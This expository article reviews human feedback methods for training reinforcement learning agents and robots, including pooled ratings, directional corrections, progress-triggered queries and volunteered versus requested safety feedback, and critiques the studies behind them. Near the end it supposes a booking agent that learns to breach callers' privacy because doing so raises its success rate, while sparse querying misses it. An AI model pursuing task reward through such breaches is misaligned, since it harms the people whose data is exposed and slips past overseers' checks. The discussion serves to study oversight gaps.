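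Pooling feedback from many trainers makes agents less dependent on who trains them, but it takes far more human time. Fifty trainers giving ten minutes each provide more than eight hours of feedback per game, whereas a GUIDE agent learns from ten minutes of one person's feedback.

Both steps also remove information that matters for safety. A comparison records which of two moments was better, but not whether either was acceptable. If the booking agent reads out a stranger's details throughout a 5-second window and the trainer rates every moment −1, all 45 comparisons are ties. Voting could also override a rare objection. If only five of 50 trainers notice that the details belong to someone else, the other 45 trainers' models can outvote theirs. One well-founded objection to an unacceptable action should be enough to start a review.

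### Corrections instead of scores

A low score tells the agent that it did something wrong without telling it what to do instead. The hints in CueLearner, such as "more to the left", give it a direction. Schiavi and colleagues train a network to predict the correction for any proposed action, then apply it repeatedly:

new action = old action + predicted correction

In the navigation task, each correction early in training changes the robot's proposed heading by about 20 degrees, so two corrections will fix a heading that is 40 degrees too far to the right. The robot uses this guidance in every other episode and explores by itself in the rest.

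In simulation, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the experience needed to learn a billiards game by about a third. It took five times as many good-or-bad ratings to have the same effect. In the navigation task, where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without collisions, 350 to 500 corrections were enough, but it took almost ten times as many ratings. Learning from demonstrations took only 50 to 100 examples there, probably because heading straight for the goal worked well and was easy to copy.

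A program supplied the feedback in all of these comparisons. In the final experiment, the researchers themselves gave 500 corrections in under 40 minutes, or less than 5 seconds each, by choosing among "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". If ratings took as long, 5,000 of them would take more than six hours. A robot trained in simulation with these corrections got through real obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

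Corrections can also make a trained robot safer or more dangerous. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its collision rate rose from 2% to 24%, and 500 corrections brought it down to 15%. In a very different building, a robot with a working sensor collided in 4% of runs without corrections. Corrections limited to 60 degrees raised the rate to 8%, and corrections of up to 180 degrees raised it to 21%. The network had learned to make small adjustments, and its large ones were unreliable. A designer should therefore limit how far such a model can change an action, and measure collisions again after each change.

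### Asking only when progress stalls

Another way to save time is to leave the person alone until the agent needs help. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called SPARQ that asks for help if performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. The person then chooses the next action. After each question the agent must wait for a while before asking another, and it stops asking when it has used up a fixed budget. The reward includes the person's feedback and a small charge for each question:

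R′ = R + β × feedback − cost of asking

They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. A program played the part of the person, and each agent trained for 50,000 steps:

| When the agent asks | Final success rate | Share of the question budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls or reverses | 100% | 13.2% |

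SPARQ and random querying each needed half as many questions as asking at every step. The experiment therefore supports asking fewer questions, but gives little reason to base them on stalled progress rather than ask at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute the good result of random querying to the simplicity of the task, and report that SPARQ learned more steadily. They leave tests with several random seeds and real robots to future work.

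### What simulated trainers leave out

Researchers often compare methods using simulated trainers, which can give consistent feedback over thousands of runs without taking up people's time. Some simulations include human failings. Karalus and Lindner made their simulated trainer respond less often and mixed random answers into its feedback, reducing the quality to 75%. Telling a TAMER agent which action would have been better still sped up learning, but telling it in which situation its action would have been right no longer clearly helped. They say that definite results will require human trainers.

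Random errors in feedback tend to cancel out over a long session, which makes them easier to handle than many of the errors human trainers make. A bored trainer may miss everything the agent does for several minutes, and a trainer whose standards rise will err in the same direction each time.

The eight people in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar task rewards, which the simulated trainer did not do. Agents trained on the human ratings still performed almost as well as those trained on simulated ones, which suggests that simulated ratings are a reasonable substitute for measuring how well a method learns the task. But ratings derived from the task reward can't reflect anything the reward doesn't measure, such as the booking agent's privacy breaches, so results based on them are weak evidence about such unacceptable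 actions.

### Volunteered and requested feedback

In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) looked at how people give feedback to robots working beside them. They screened 199 publications and found 20 studies that trained robots with feedback from real people and measured effects on both the robot and the people. Many were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants, and only one of the 20 measured whether people felt safe.

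They then ran a virtual reality experiment in which participants sorted objects in a workshop while a humanoid robot brought and removed crates, sometimes crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants could answer the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group opened the question whenever they wanted. The other group got it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes.

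The researchers recruited 48 people from their own institute in Germany and excluded four who gave no feedback, which left 44:

| | Volunteered | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 21 |
| Responses per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Positive responses | 78% | 93% |

People who were asked for feedback responded more often than those who volunteered it, with no clear difference in mental workload or time per response. But the volunteers gave more negative feedback, at roughly 1.2 thumbs-downs per person compared with 0.6.

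Volunteered feedback also matched people's feelings of safety better. After the session, participants answered eight questions about how safe they had felt. Among the volunteers, each one-unit rise on the normalised safety score multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9. In the other group it multiplied them by only about 1.1, so their feedback was almost unrelated to how safe they had felt. The sample was small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its 95% interval excludes zero.

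Coroiu and colleagues also conclude that volunteered feedback is more sensitive to physical safety violations, but their data give this little support. They measured danger as 1 divided by the number of seconds until a collision, so a robot 2 seconds away scores 0.5, and took the highest value in the 5 seconds before each response. For danger to the participant, the two groups differed only weakly, with an interval that includes zero. The estimated difference is also in the opposite direction to their conclusion, because volunteers were no more likely to give a thumbs-down after the robot had come closer to them. Volunteers were more likely to give a thumbs-down after closer approaches to the other two robots, but the estimates are too uncertain to show a difference between the groups. Because the researchers measured danger only before responses, the experiment can't show how many close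 approaches went unreported in either group.

Other features of the design may have made requested feedback look worse. The question appeared just after the robot completed a delivery, when people may have been pleased with it. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so its distance was always literally "sufficient". Excluding the silent participants may have made volunteered feedback look better, because a worker who never opens the question reports no danger. The experiment did not train a robot on either kind of feedback.

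Still, it points to a problem with asking less often. The question after every third crate and SPARQ's questions both follow the progress of the task, but danger doesn't necessarily follow it. Suppose the booking agent learns that breaching privacy raises its success rate from 60% to 90%. While the rate is rising, SPARQ doesn't ask for help, and by the time it levels off, the agent is breaching privacy in most calls. Reviewing every third call would be better, but the reviewer would hear only about eight of every 25 breaches.

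Relying on volunteered feedback has the opposite weakness: somebody has to pay attention all the time. A designer could combine the two methods by keeping a report button available throughout and also requesting feedback at risky moments. The workshop robot, for instance, could request feedback whenever it had come unusually close to someone. These requests would cover the dangers the designer thought of, and people could use the button to report others.
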